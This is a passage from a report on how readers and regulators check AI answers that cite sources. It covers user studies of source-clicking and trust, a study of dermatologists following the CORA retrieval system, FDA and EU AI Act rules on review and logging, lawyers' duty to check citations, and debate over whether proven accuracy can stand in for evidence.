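share of flags that are correct > 1 / (1 + c)

where *c* is the harm of missing an answer from memory divided by the harm of a false alarm. If both are equally harmful, more than half the flags must be correct, and the best result for any of the six models was 45 percent. If a miss is five times as harmful, one correct flag in six is enough, but readers would have to check many sound citations.

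A hospital could instead test the whole system before using it. Staff could change thresholds in a separate copy of the guidelines, ask questions whose answers should change, and count how often the answers do change. Each question needs only one extra answer from the model, and the test works with commercial models too. To avoid the error with titles, staff would have to change each threshold everywhere it appears.

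## Do experts check the evidence, and does it protect them?

Testing a system before use can't catch every mistake, so the reader has to catch some of them. If the drug X answer had recommended 7 mg, a doctor could have caught the error by opening the 2019 guideline. Much of the research on whether people open sources involves students and the general public, whose questions and motives differ from those of a doctor with a patient waiting.

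### How often do people open the sources?

People rarely check the cited sources in ordinary web searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed browsing by 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the page. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1 percent of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of these visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary.

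The 1 percent figure is approximate because the researchers collected the search pages in April, so some people may have seen a different summary, and because they matched clicks only against the first three sources. Many of the searches were probably too trivial to need checking.

Checking was more common, though still unusual, in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), which asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Their average satisfaction ratings for the systems were still mostly above 4 out of 5.

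How often people click on sources seems to depend heavily on the setting. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded a clicking rate of 63.8 percent when they asked 16 people to think aloud, but only 25.8 percent in an online experiment with 308 people. The online average covers very different behavior, since 189 participants never clicked on a source while 45 did so in all four tasks that offered any.

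### Do citations make people trust an answer?

Citations can raise trust even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 online participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each group's answers came with zero, one or five citations. In some groups the citations were web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, and in others they were random pages from other participants' questions.

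Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants had to hover over a citation's number to see the link's address, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations (average ratings of 7.55 and 7.73). Seeing the address may have removed the increase in trust, but participants who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to look.

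In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, in which a representative sample of 4,927 US adults rated AI search answers to nine questions on public affairs. References raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was statistically significant for inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not for vaccines or healthcare.

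The two experiments gave different results on whether bad references raise trust less than good ones. This may be because a web address taken from another person's question often looks out of place, while an invented reference can seem to fit.

Both experiments measured what people said about their trust, which may differ from what they do. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured whether people accepted the answer. They chose factual questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, and supplied AI answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often participants agreed with the AI.

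| | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them somewhat more discerning, since they agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. But the sources in this experiment were all real and mostly accurate, which may not be true in ordinary use. Seo and colleagues found that about three in ten cited sentences misrepresented their source.

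Opening a source helped only modestly. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 37.0 percent of the cases where they opened a source and 24.2 percent of those where they didn't. Across all questions with sources, participants took 2.1 minutes when they opened one and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

### A test with physicians

For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Twenty of them had at least ten years of experience after their specialist training. The physicians used CORA, a retrieval system the team had built for the study.

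Like the systems described earlier, CORA searches until a model rates the evidence as sufficient, with a limit of three rounds. Another model then answers from the ten best passages and lists the ones it used. In this study, the passages came from clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook.

The team first tested CORA without physicians. With GPT-5 as the answering model, retrieval raised accuracy on examination questions only slightly, from 92.7 to 93.0 percent. With Gemma 3, a weaker open model, accuracy rose from 76.9 to 85.5 percent. The gains were larger on case reports published after the models' training, where GPT-5 rose from 77.1 to 80.5 percent and Gemma 3 from 37.5 to 60.2 percent. These figures cover only the questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of each set.

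For the test with physicians, the team chose Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. The physician chose an answer without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and its sources, with relevant sentences highlighted, and rated whether each source supported the answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

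Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent before they saw CORA's answer to 82.6 percent afterwards. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 did worse.

An average like this can conceal new mistakes, so the researchers also measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They used two rates:

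Relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected / cases where the system was right and the physician was wrong = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the system was wrong and the physician was right = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Ideally both rates would be 100 percent. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little scrutiny. If it had led the physicians to simply defer to CORA, the first rate would have been close to 100 percent and the second close to zero. They were more selective, but their choices depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

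| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| System right, physician wrong | 93 of 121 adopted the right answer (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| System wrong, physician right | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the physicians saw no support, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice, but also two thirds of the right advice. When they saw support, they accepted most of the right advice and gave up 15 of their 23 correct answers.

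### Was it reasonable to follow the system?

The counts in the table also show how often the system was right when it disagreed with the physician and one of them had the right answer. It was right in 121 of 144 such cases (84 percent) with apparent support and 50 of 75 (67 percent) without it.

A physician who followed the system whenever they disagreed and it had apparent support would therefore have been right 121 times out of 144. The physicians in the study were right 101 times. They adopted 93 right answers from the system and kept 8 right answers of their own. Even without apparent support, the system was right twice as often as the physicians. Over all 736 decisions, the published counts imply that the system was right 644 times, or 87.5 percent, so it was more accurate alone than the physicians were with its help.

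In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose two standards for judging whether a person relies on advice appropriately. Under the outcome-graded standard, the person should accept advice that turns out to be right and reject advice that turns out to be wrong. Under the strategy-graded standard, the person should follow whichever party is more likely to be right, given what is known at the time. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard because nobody can apply the other until the result is known. By the standard they prefer, many of the physicians who gave up a correct answer made a reasonable choice, although nobody had told them how accurate CORA was.

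Deferring to the system was therefore reasonable on average, but in a clinic each of those 15 decisions could have replaced a correct treatment with a wrong one. In the disagreements, the physicians saw support for 71 percent of the system's right answers and 48 percent of its wrong ones. Apparent support was therefore only a modest reason to believe an answer, and the physicians would have needed a better signal to tell when to defer.

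Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can match the subject of an answer without containing the evidence that would establish it. For example, a passage about the right disease and the right drug may look like support for a dose it never mentions. Their claim that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer seems too strong. The 2019 guideline does support 10 mg of drug X, and a physician who rated it as supportive would have read it correctly. Some of the 23 cases could be like this, and closer reading wouldn't have helped in those.

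### Limits of the physician study

The most worrying figure, 8 of 23, comes from a very small group, so its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 17 to 53 percent. The interval for the 25 cases without apparent support is 79 to 100 percent. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers also didn't control which answers had supporting citations. They relied on ratings the physicians gave after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously, so the change of mind could have caused the rating instead of the other way round. A stronger experiment would pair right and wrong answers with good, irrelevant, contradictory and missing citations, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

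The study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answers without citations or that reconsidered its own answers without CORA, so the gain of 11.8 percentage points could come from the answers, the citations, the chance to reconsider or some combination. The researchers also chose questions for which CORA had rated its evidence sufficient, and they told participants not to consult other sources. A doctor in practice could look for a newer guideline, but would also face questions for which CORA finds much less evidence.

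The physicians had to rate every source before they could continue, so the study shows what happened when experts looked at the evidence, but not how often they would look without being asked.

Chanda and colleagues cite earlier studies in which bad advice misled doctors even though it included no citations. In one trial, flawed suggestions from a language model lowered the accuracy of physicians who had training in AI. In another study, heatmaps that marked the relevant part of an X-ray made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses. Citations may therefore be one of several kinds of display that make people more willing to agree with advice.

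### When can a reader verify an answer?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Their standard for success is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The physicians with CORA did better than the physicians alone but not better than CORA alone, so they didn't meet this standard.

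Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way through. Without the route, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less effort than finding it. By contrast, a list of the features that influenced an AI's prediction describes how the AI reached its answer but usually doesn't let anyone check whether the answer is right.

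Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 decision tasks. The explanation allowed verification in five, all of which showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the remaining three, people did just as well without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and they may have known the results when they did so.

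A quotation from a trusted source is one of the few kinds of explanation that can pass this test. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and shows an encyclopedia sentence giving Ulm as his birthplace, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. This is also why Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, it matters less whether the explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer.

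The drug X question is harder to verify, as another of Fok and Weld's maze examples shows. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest. A route drawn to one exit shows that the exit can be reached, but not that the other two are further away. They expect people would need to see the shortest route to every exit. Similarly, the sentence from the 2019 guideline shows that a guideline set the threshold at 25 ml/min. To verify that 10 mg is the right dose today, the doctor would also need evidence that no later guideline had changed it.

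### Is checking worth the effort?

People may choose not to check an AI's answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is often a choice and not simply a bias. In their account, people weigh the effort and benefit of checking against accepting the AI's answer, which takes no effort.

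In five studies, a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, probably because checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. On harder mazes, an explanation made them accept fewer wrong answers. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to understand and when a correct answer earned more money.

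For a cited answer, the same reasoning might look like this in simplified form:

Check if p × d × H > C

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, H the harm that catching it would prevent, and C the time and effort of checking. A doctor who has found the system reliable for months will estimate p as low and check less, even if the few remaining errors are serious. For drug X, opening the cited guideline takes little time, but d is close to zero because the guideline agrees with the answer. Searching the publisher's website for a revision takes longer but is much more likely to reveal the mistake.

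The maze studies differ from medicine in two ways. A person can see with certainty that a line crosses a wall, and a small payment is a weak substitute for responsibility for a patient. Higher stakes should make doctors check more, though they have less time to do so in a busy clinic.

Developers can make evidence easier to check by changing how their systems write answers. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) compared seven systems that ranged from lists of source excerpts to freely written answers. The questions included requests for medical advice. For one set of answers, GPT-4 first wrote a version made up largely of quotations, then rewrote it as a close paraphrase, a shorter summary and a version with added information, so all the versions started from the same evidence.

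As the answers moved further from the wording of the sources, people took up to three times as long to verify the cited information, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half. Readers only have to check that the context doesn't change the meaning of an exact quotation, but if the source is paraphrased, they also have to check that the new wording is faithful. For example, a reader can quickly find "Halve the dose when clearance is below 25 ml/min" in a guideline, but to check "no adjustment is needed at this level of kidney function", they have to work out which rule it came from and apply it again.

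People also rated freely worded answers as up to 200 percent more useful than quotations. A system could place a short, freely worded answer next to the decisive quotation, so the reader would have to compare only those two texts.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

One suggestion is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it doesn't anchor their judgment. Every physician in the CORA study decided first, so we can't tell from that study whether this helped. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with related measures, called cognitive forcing functions, such as a delay before the AI's explanation appears. These made people accept fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which could make such designs hard to keep in use. Deciding first may also help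 little when a doctor asks about an unfamiliar drug and has no initial answer.

Where sources appear on the screen can affect how well people use them. In *Seeing to Think*, He and Liu (2026) asked 372 people to write short essays on policy questions with help from a chatbot. They compared four ways of showing sources: a collapsible list, cards that appeared when the user hovered over a citation, a list at the end of the answer, and a sidebar that kept each source level with the text that cited it. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored higher for critical thinking and synthesis than people with the other layouts. Software scored the essays. Because everyone had to cite at least four sources, the study doesn't show whether people would have opened them by choice.

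Highlighting can show which text is relevant or how confident the AI is. In the CORA study, a model highlighted the sentences relevant to the question, which saved reading time, but all the physicians had this help, so its effect is unknown. Li and Aral tested colours that showed how confident the AI was in each part of an answer. Colouring only the uncertain parts lowered trust, and colouring the confident parts as well lowered it less. An ideal signal would have lowered trust only in the doubtful parts.

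Plain warnings about weak evidence have had more encouraging results. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) showed crowd workers two answers to the same question, one based on good sources and one on poor sources or none. The workers chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after reading truthful notes about both. A note might state that an answer had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic. They preferred the better-sourced answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before reading the notes and 165 after.

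The test was small, and six of the 21 workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The workers compared two answers, one better than the other, while a doctor usually sees only one. Even with the notes, they failed to prefer the better answer 45 percent of the time, sometimes because the weaker one seemed clearer or more practical.

The researchers could write accurate notes because they had made one answer worse on purpose. A deployed system has to estimate the quality of its own evidence. In the drug X run, the system rated its evidence sufficient, so a warning based on that rating would not have appeared.

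Chanda and colleagues propose similar warnings for physicians, along with labels that show whether a source proves an answer or only covers the same subject, and a compulsory check before a physician changes an answer. They haven't yet tested these designs. Fok and Weld discuss a system that presents evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one. For drug X, the doctor might see the cases for 10 mg and 5 mg side by side and notice that the two guidelines have different dates, if the search had found both guidelines.

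## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

A doctor can notice that a guideline dates from 2019 only if the system shows the date. US regulators recommend that clinical software show such dates, and EU law will require some AI systems to keep logs. Lawyers must check their citations regardless of what their software shows or records.

### Independent review under US law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from that category. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is FDA's current guidance on the exclusion. The agency issued it on 6 January and reissued it with minor corrections on 29 January. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it indicates which software FDA intends to regulate.

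To fall outside the definition of a device, software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

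If software fails a criterion, the FDA can regulate it as a device, but the software isn't banned. Software that advises patients instead of professionals always fails the third criterion. So does software that gives a specific instruction such as "Give 10 mg", although the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

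For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, and how the developers built and tested it. The output should show any gaps in the patient's data. Users should also be able to identify and consult the sources and see the date or version of any guideline. The software should put the most important information for the decision first, to avoid overloading users.

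Two examples in the guidance show how much access to the sources matters. In both, software ranks treatments by comparing a patient's record with a database of clinical studies. The cancer drug software meets the criterion because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and shows which studies best match the patient. The depression software fails because it doesn't make the full reports available or show which studies match best. By this standard, a summary of the 2019 guideline without access to the original would probably fail too.

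The guidance is also relevant to the outdated threshold for drug X. In a footnote about prescribing information, the FDA recommends keeping it up to date and giving users a way to reach the current version, such as a link to DailyMed, a US database of drug labels. A similar link to the guideline publisher's website could have led the doctor to the 2025 revision. But a link helps only if the doctor follows it, and the FDA doesn't recommend in the footnote that the software check for a newer version before every answer.

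Another recommendation is to explain how the software applied its logic to the patient, and it is less clear how a language model can do this. Software with fixed rules can show which rule it used, but a model's written explanation may leave out what influenced the answer. At a town hall for industry, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software with a language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. The agency had no specific usability tests to recommend, though it may ask a developer for test results in doubtful cases. Developers therefore can't be sure that exact quotations and working links are enough.

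### Time pressure and automation bias

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion even if its sources are excellent, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review them. For example, software that recommends care for chronic back pain can qualify for the FDA's lenient treatment, but the same software for acute back pain after an injury can't, because the patient may need immediate care.

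At the town hall, the FDA explained that software for acute care can still meet the criterion, as can some software that predicts harm within 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A system that answers dosing questions for routine prescriptions might therefore meet the criterion, while the same system marketed for use during resuscitation probably would not.

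The FDA's reasoning is based on automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA says this bias is stronger in urgent situations, citing only a 2004 conference paper. The test of physicians with CORA suggests that over-reliance also occurs outside emergencies.

The fourth criterion concerns what the professional can review when making the decision. It doesn't call for a log of the searches.

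### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a clinical system, the provider would usually be a software company and the deployer a hospital.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
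|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Instructions help the deployer interpret the output and, where relevant, collect and interpret the logs |
| 14 | Provider | The design lets people oversee the system effectively |
| 19 | Provider | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent people oversee the system, and the deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

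None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain tools for judges, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, which include medical devices.

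Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. The recital that explains this exemption gives no examples of a significant change, so it is uncertain whether replacing the answering model would count. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Which expert systems does the Act cover?

An AI system that answers medical questions is high-risk under Annex I if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendment allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where the rules for a product already give equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. This power doesn't cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to keep the logs it controls,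 but the rules on what the system must record could change.

The classification of a legal AI system depends on its intended users. Annex III, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A research tool intended only for law firms doesn't fit this description, even if it makes the same mistakes.

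According to the European Commission, a tool for judges is covered if it selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case, but not if it only searches by keyword or area of law, in which case it counts as a search engine. *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) shows that the Commission was still working on its detailed guidance in May 2026.

Many scientific systems probably fall outside both annexes. PRINCE, for example, helps Bayer's scientists search old study reports. That is not a judicial use, and it does not appear to be the function of a medical device. Bayer may still want detailed logs for its own purposes.

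### Must a log contain the retrieved text?

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a system to be able to record events that help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and supervise its operation. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

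The reference database is roughly equivalent to the index in a retrieval system, so a similar list for clinical systems might require logs to record the index version. Without such a list, a provider could argue that timestamps, model names and error codes are enough. A regulator could reply that nobody can identify the risk of outdated guidelines from a log that doesn't show which guidelines the system used. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but future standards or court rulings will have to settle the point.

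Article 12 also doesn't mention hash chains or an independent second record. The retention duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, so they may not cover the records of an outside search service. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A patient may complain much later, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may not have the records it needs to investigate.

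The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to ensure that input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose. Retrieved passages seem to fit the Act's definition of input data, which is data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce its output. If so, a hospital that maintains its own index might have to keep the guidelines in it current, though the Act doesn't explicitly mention document collections.

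### What must human overseers be able to do?

Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk even when used as instructed must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system's design must enable overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning on the screen might satisfy part of this, but a doctor can be aware of the bias and still not know which answer is wrong. The Act sets no limit on how often users may accept bad advice, so a provider could comply without measuring whether its design reduces over-reliance.

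The FDA and the EU deal with automation bias differently. The FDA considers whether the professional has the time and information to review a recommendation, and if not, it may regulate the software as a device. The EU treats the system as high-risk for other reasons, then requires its design to help overseers stay alert to this bias.

### Lawyers must check the authorities themselves

Lawyers already have a duty to verify their citations. In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee concluded that lawyers must review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. For other work, how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets the model rules that US states base their own on.

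The High Court in London ruled similarly in June 2025, in its joint judgment on *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research. Possible sanctions range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

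In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on legal research by the client. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 didn't exist. Many of the real ones didn't contain the quoted words or didn't support the argument. A tool that only checked whether each case existed would have missed the errors in the real cases. A lawyer also has to read each case and check whether a later court overruled it. Lawyers usually do this second check with a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case.

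Exact quotations with page numbers make checking faster. A log could help a law firm find out how a false citation got into a draft, but it wouldn't excuse a lawyer who hadn't checked it.

### Full logs and confidentiality

A log useful to an auditor may contain information the organisation has to protect. The drug X log could show that a named patient has poor kidney function. A law firm's log could reveal which defence a client is considering. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between lawyers and clients, may depend on keeping that information confidential. Under the American Bar Association's opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from its inputs and might disclose that information to others.

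In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. It limits organisations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation, and forbids them to keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act. Data protection law also overrides both retention articles where it sets a different rule.

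The vagueness of Article 12 makes this conflict harder to resolve. If the Act required clinical systems to record the full query, a hospital could cite that obligation when a patient asked for erasure. Because the Act only requires systems to record "events" relevant to certain purposes, the hospital has to justify each field it keeps. Until the duty applies, the hospital needs another legal reason to keep the data, such as the rules on medical records.

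Organisations can reduce the conflict, but each method makes some audits harder.

| Method | Use with the drug X log | Cost to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Redact identity | Remove the patient's name and record number | Can't compare the log with the patient's chart |
| Redact clinical details | Also remove "28 ml/min" | Can't tell whether 10 mg was the wrong dose |
| Replace the name with a code | Keep the key to the codes in a separate place | Depends on whoever holds the key |
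| Restrict access | Only the hospital's pharmacists can read full entries | Outside auditors may see only what the hospital selects |
| Limit retention | Delete the log after six months | Can't investigate later complaints |
| Store hashes in place of text | Delete the patient's question but keep its hash | Can confirm a surviving copy but can't recover the text |

Automatic redaction is also risky. It may leave in a rare diagnosis that identifies the patient, and if it removed every number, it would delete the guideline's threshold of 25 along with the patient's clearance.

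A hospital can avoid some of these drawbacks by setting different retention periods for different fields. The index version, the guideline text and the query "drug X dose low kidney clearance" don't identify anyone on their own. If the hospital separates them from the patient's details, it may be able to keep them for years and delete the rest much sooner. An auditor could still find out why the search missed the 2025 revision, but would need the patient's chart to tell whether the mistake affected the dose.

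This works less well in law, where the query itself is often sensitive. A search for temporary insanity as a defence in Missouri may reveal a client's strategy even if it doesn't name the client. An auditor can't judge whether the search was suitable if the firm redacts the query. But if the firm keeps the query, it has to restrict access, and an outside auditor may have to rely on the firm's account of the search.

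## Are these properties necessary for safe use, and why are they not sufficient?

Readable evidence and full logs cost money, take up readers' time and create privacy risks. A hospital could reasonably ask whether it needs them at all, or whether a system that is right often enough would do. The argument that safe use requires them has three premises:

1. Safe use requires that someone can catch a wrong answer before acting on it, or trace it afterwards.
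2. The user can't catch a wrong answer from its text alone.
3. Catching a wrong answer requires the evidence behind it, and tracing it requires a record of the run.

Even if all three are true, they show only that safe use requires evidence or a log, because in this version either catching an error or tracing it is enough. A hospital still has good reason to want both, since catching the error protects the patient waiting for a dose and tracing it protects later patients.

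The answer's text alone isn't enough to catch plausible errors, which are the more dangerous kind. A doctor would probably question a 1,000 mg dose of drug X without seeing a source, but 10 mg looks as credible as 5 mg. It is more debatable whether catching or tracing an error requires the system's own evidence and record.

### Can proven accuracy replace evidence?

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors can rely on an opaque tool if careful testing has established its accuracy. Doctors often work this way already. They prescribe lithium for mood disorders although nobody can fully explain why it works. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) discusses this example at length. A plausible explanation can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because they expected this to stop the cancer returning, until trials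 showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

By the same reasoning, a hospital could test a dosing system on thousands of questions and adopt it if it made fewer mistakes than the alternatives. Choosing a less accurate system because it displays its sources would then harm some patients.

London mainly argues against requiring that people understand how a model reaches its result. As *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out, people can examine the inputs and outputs of a black box even when they can't follow its reasoning. Retrieved passages are inputs, so a system can display its evidence, log its searches and still be a black box in London's sense. But if good results can make up for missing explanations, they might also make up for missing sources.

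That is most convincing for a narrow task, such as detecting one eye disease in photographs. A retrieval system receives questions about doses, drug interactions, pregnancy and rare diseases, so an average score can hide poor performance on one kind of question. If a test of 1,000 questions includes 10 about recently revised guidelines, a system that gets only those 10 wrong still scores 99 percent.

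A system that is accurate in tests may also be less accurate in the clinic, even on a narrow task. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90 percent accurate on sharp, well-lit images. In practice, many images were blurred, dark or off centre, and the system read them poorly or not at all, which made it a burden for the nurses. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies, reports a similar drop for a model that sorted patients into three groups from brain scans. It was 94 percent accurate on data from its own collection and 86 percent on data from another.

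Test results also go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that correctly learns to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may keep predicting severe cancer in people with that postcode after the extra danger has gone. Some of these people have unnecessary surgery, which is hard to recognise because a patient who never needed the operation looks like one it cured. The paper contrasts the algorithm with aspirin, which works in the same way from one year to the next.

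A retrieval system can change even more often, because every update to its index may alter its answers. In *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, a letter on antibiotics for preventing heart infections, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) stress that performance depends on the whole setup, including the prompt and the retrieval settings. In the study they discuss, adding retrieval made two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, less accurate. A hospital therefore can't assume that a test of the model alone, or of last year's setup, applies to the system it runs today.

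A 2024 test on drug X would have rightly counted 10 mg as correct. The revision made that result obsolete without any change to the software. London does want hospitals to limit each tool to tasks on which they have tested it, and to keep reassessing its accuracy. The argument is strong for stable, well-defined tasks that meet these conditions, but open-ended questions about changing guidelines rarely do.

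### A reliable system and a single patient

A related account, computational reliabilism, is based on reliability but requires more than a high test score. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a person can justifiably believe a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff can trust a dose because they know the system is reliable, even if they can't follow its calculation.

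To establish reliability, developers compare the system's results with known solutions and experimental data. They also check that the results don't depend on an arbitrary modelling choice, look at the successes and failures of earlier versions, and draw on expert judgment.

High accuracy alone doesn't justify believing a system's output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes a neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photos into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of around 95 percent. When its developers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe that a person is a criminal because of their face. The network's success at sorting those photos doesn't supply a scientific reason for the belief.

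Durán and Jongsma also object to the usual methods of making models transparent. If a second program explains the first, somebody has to establish that the explanation is correct, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a serious problem for a summary or rationale that a model writes about its own answer, but much less of one for a sentence copied word for word from a guideline, because a doctor can read and judge it without trusting another model.

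Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency isn't entirely consistent. They argue that reliability doesn't require transparency, but elsewhere in the same paper they call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, as Véliz and colleagues noticed. *Response to our reviewers* (2021), their reply to critics, again presents reliability as an alternative to transparency.

A reliable result is not enough to act on, because people still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill.

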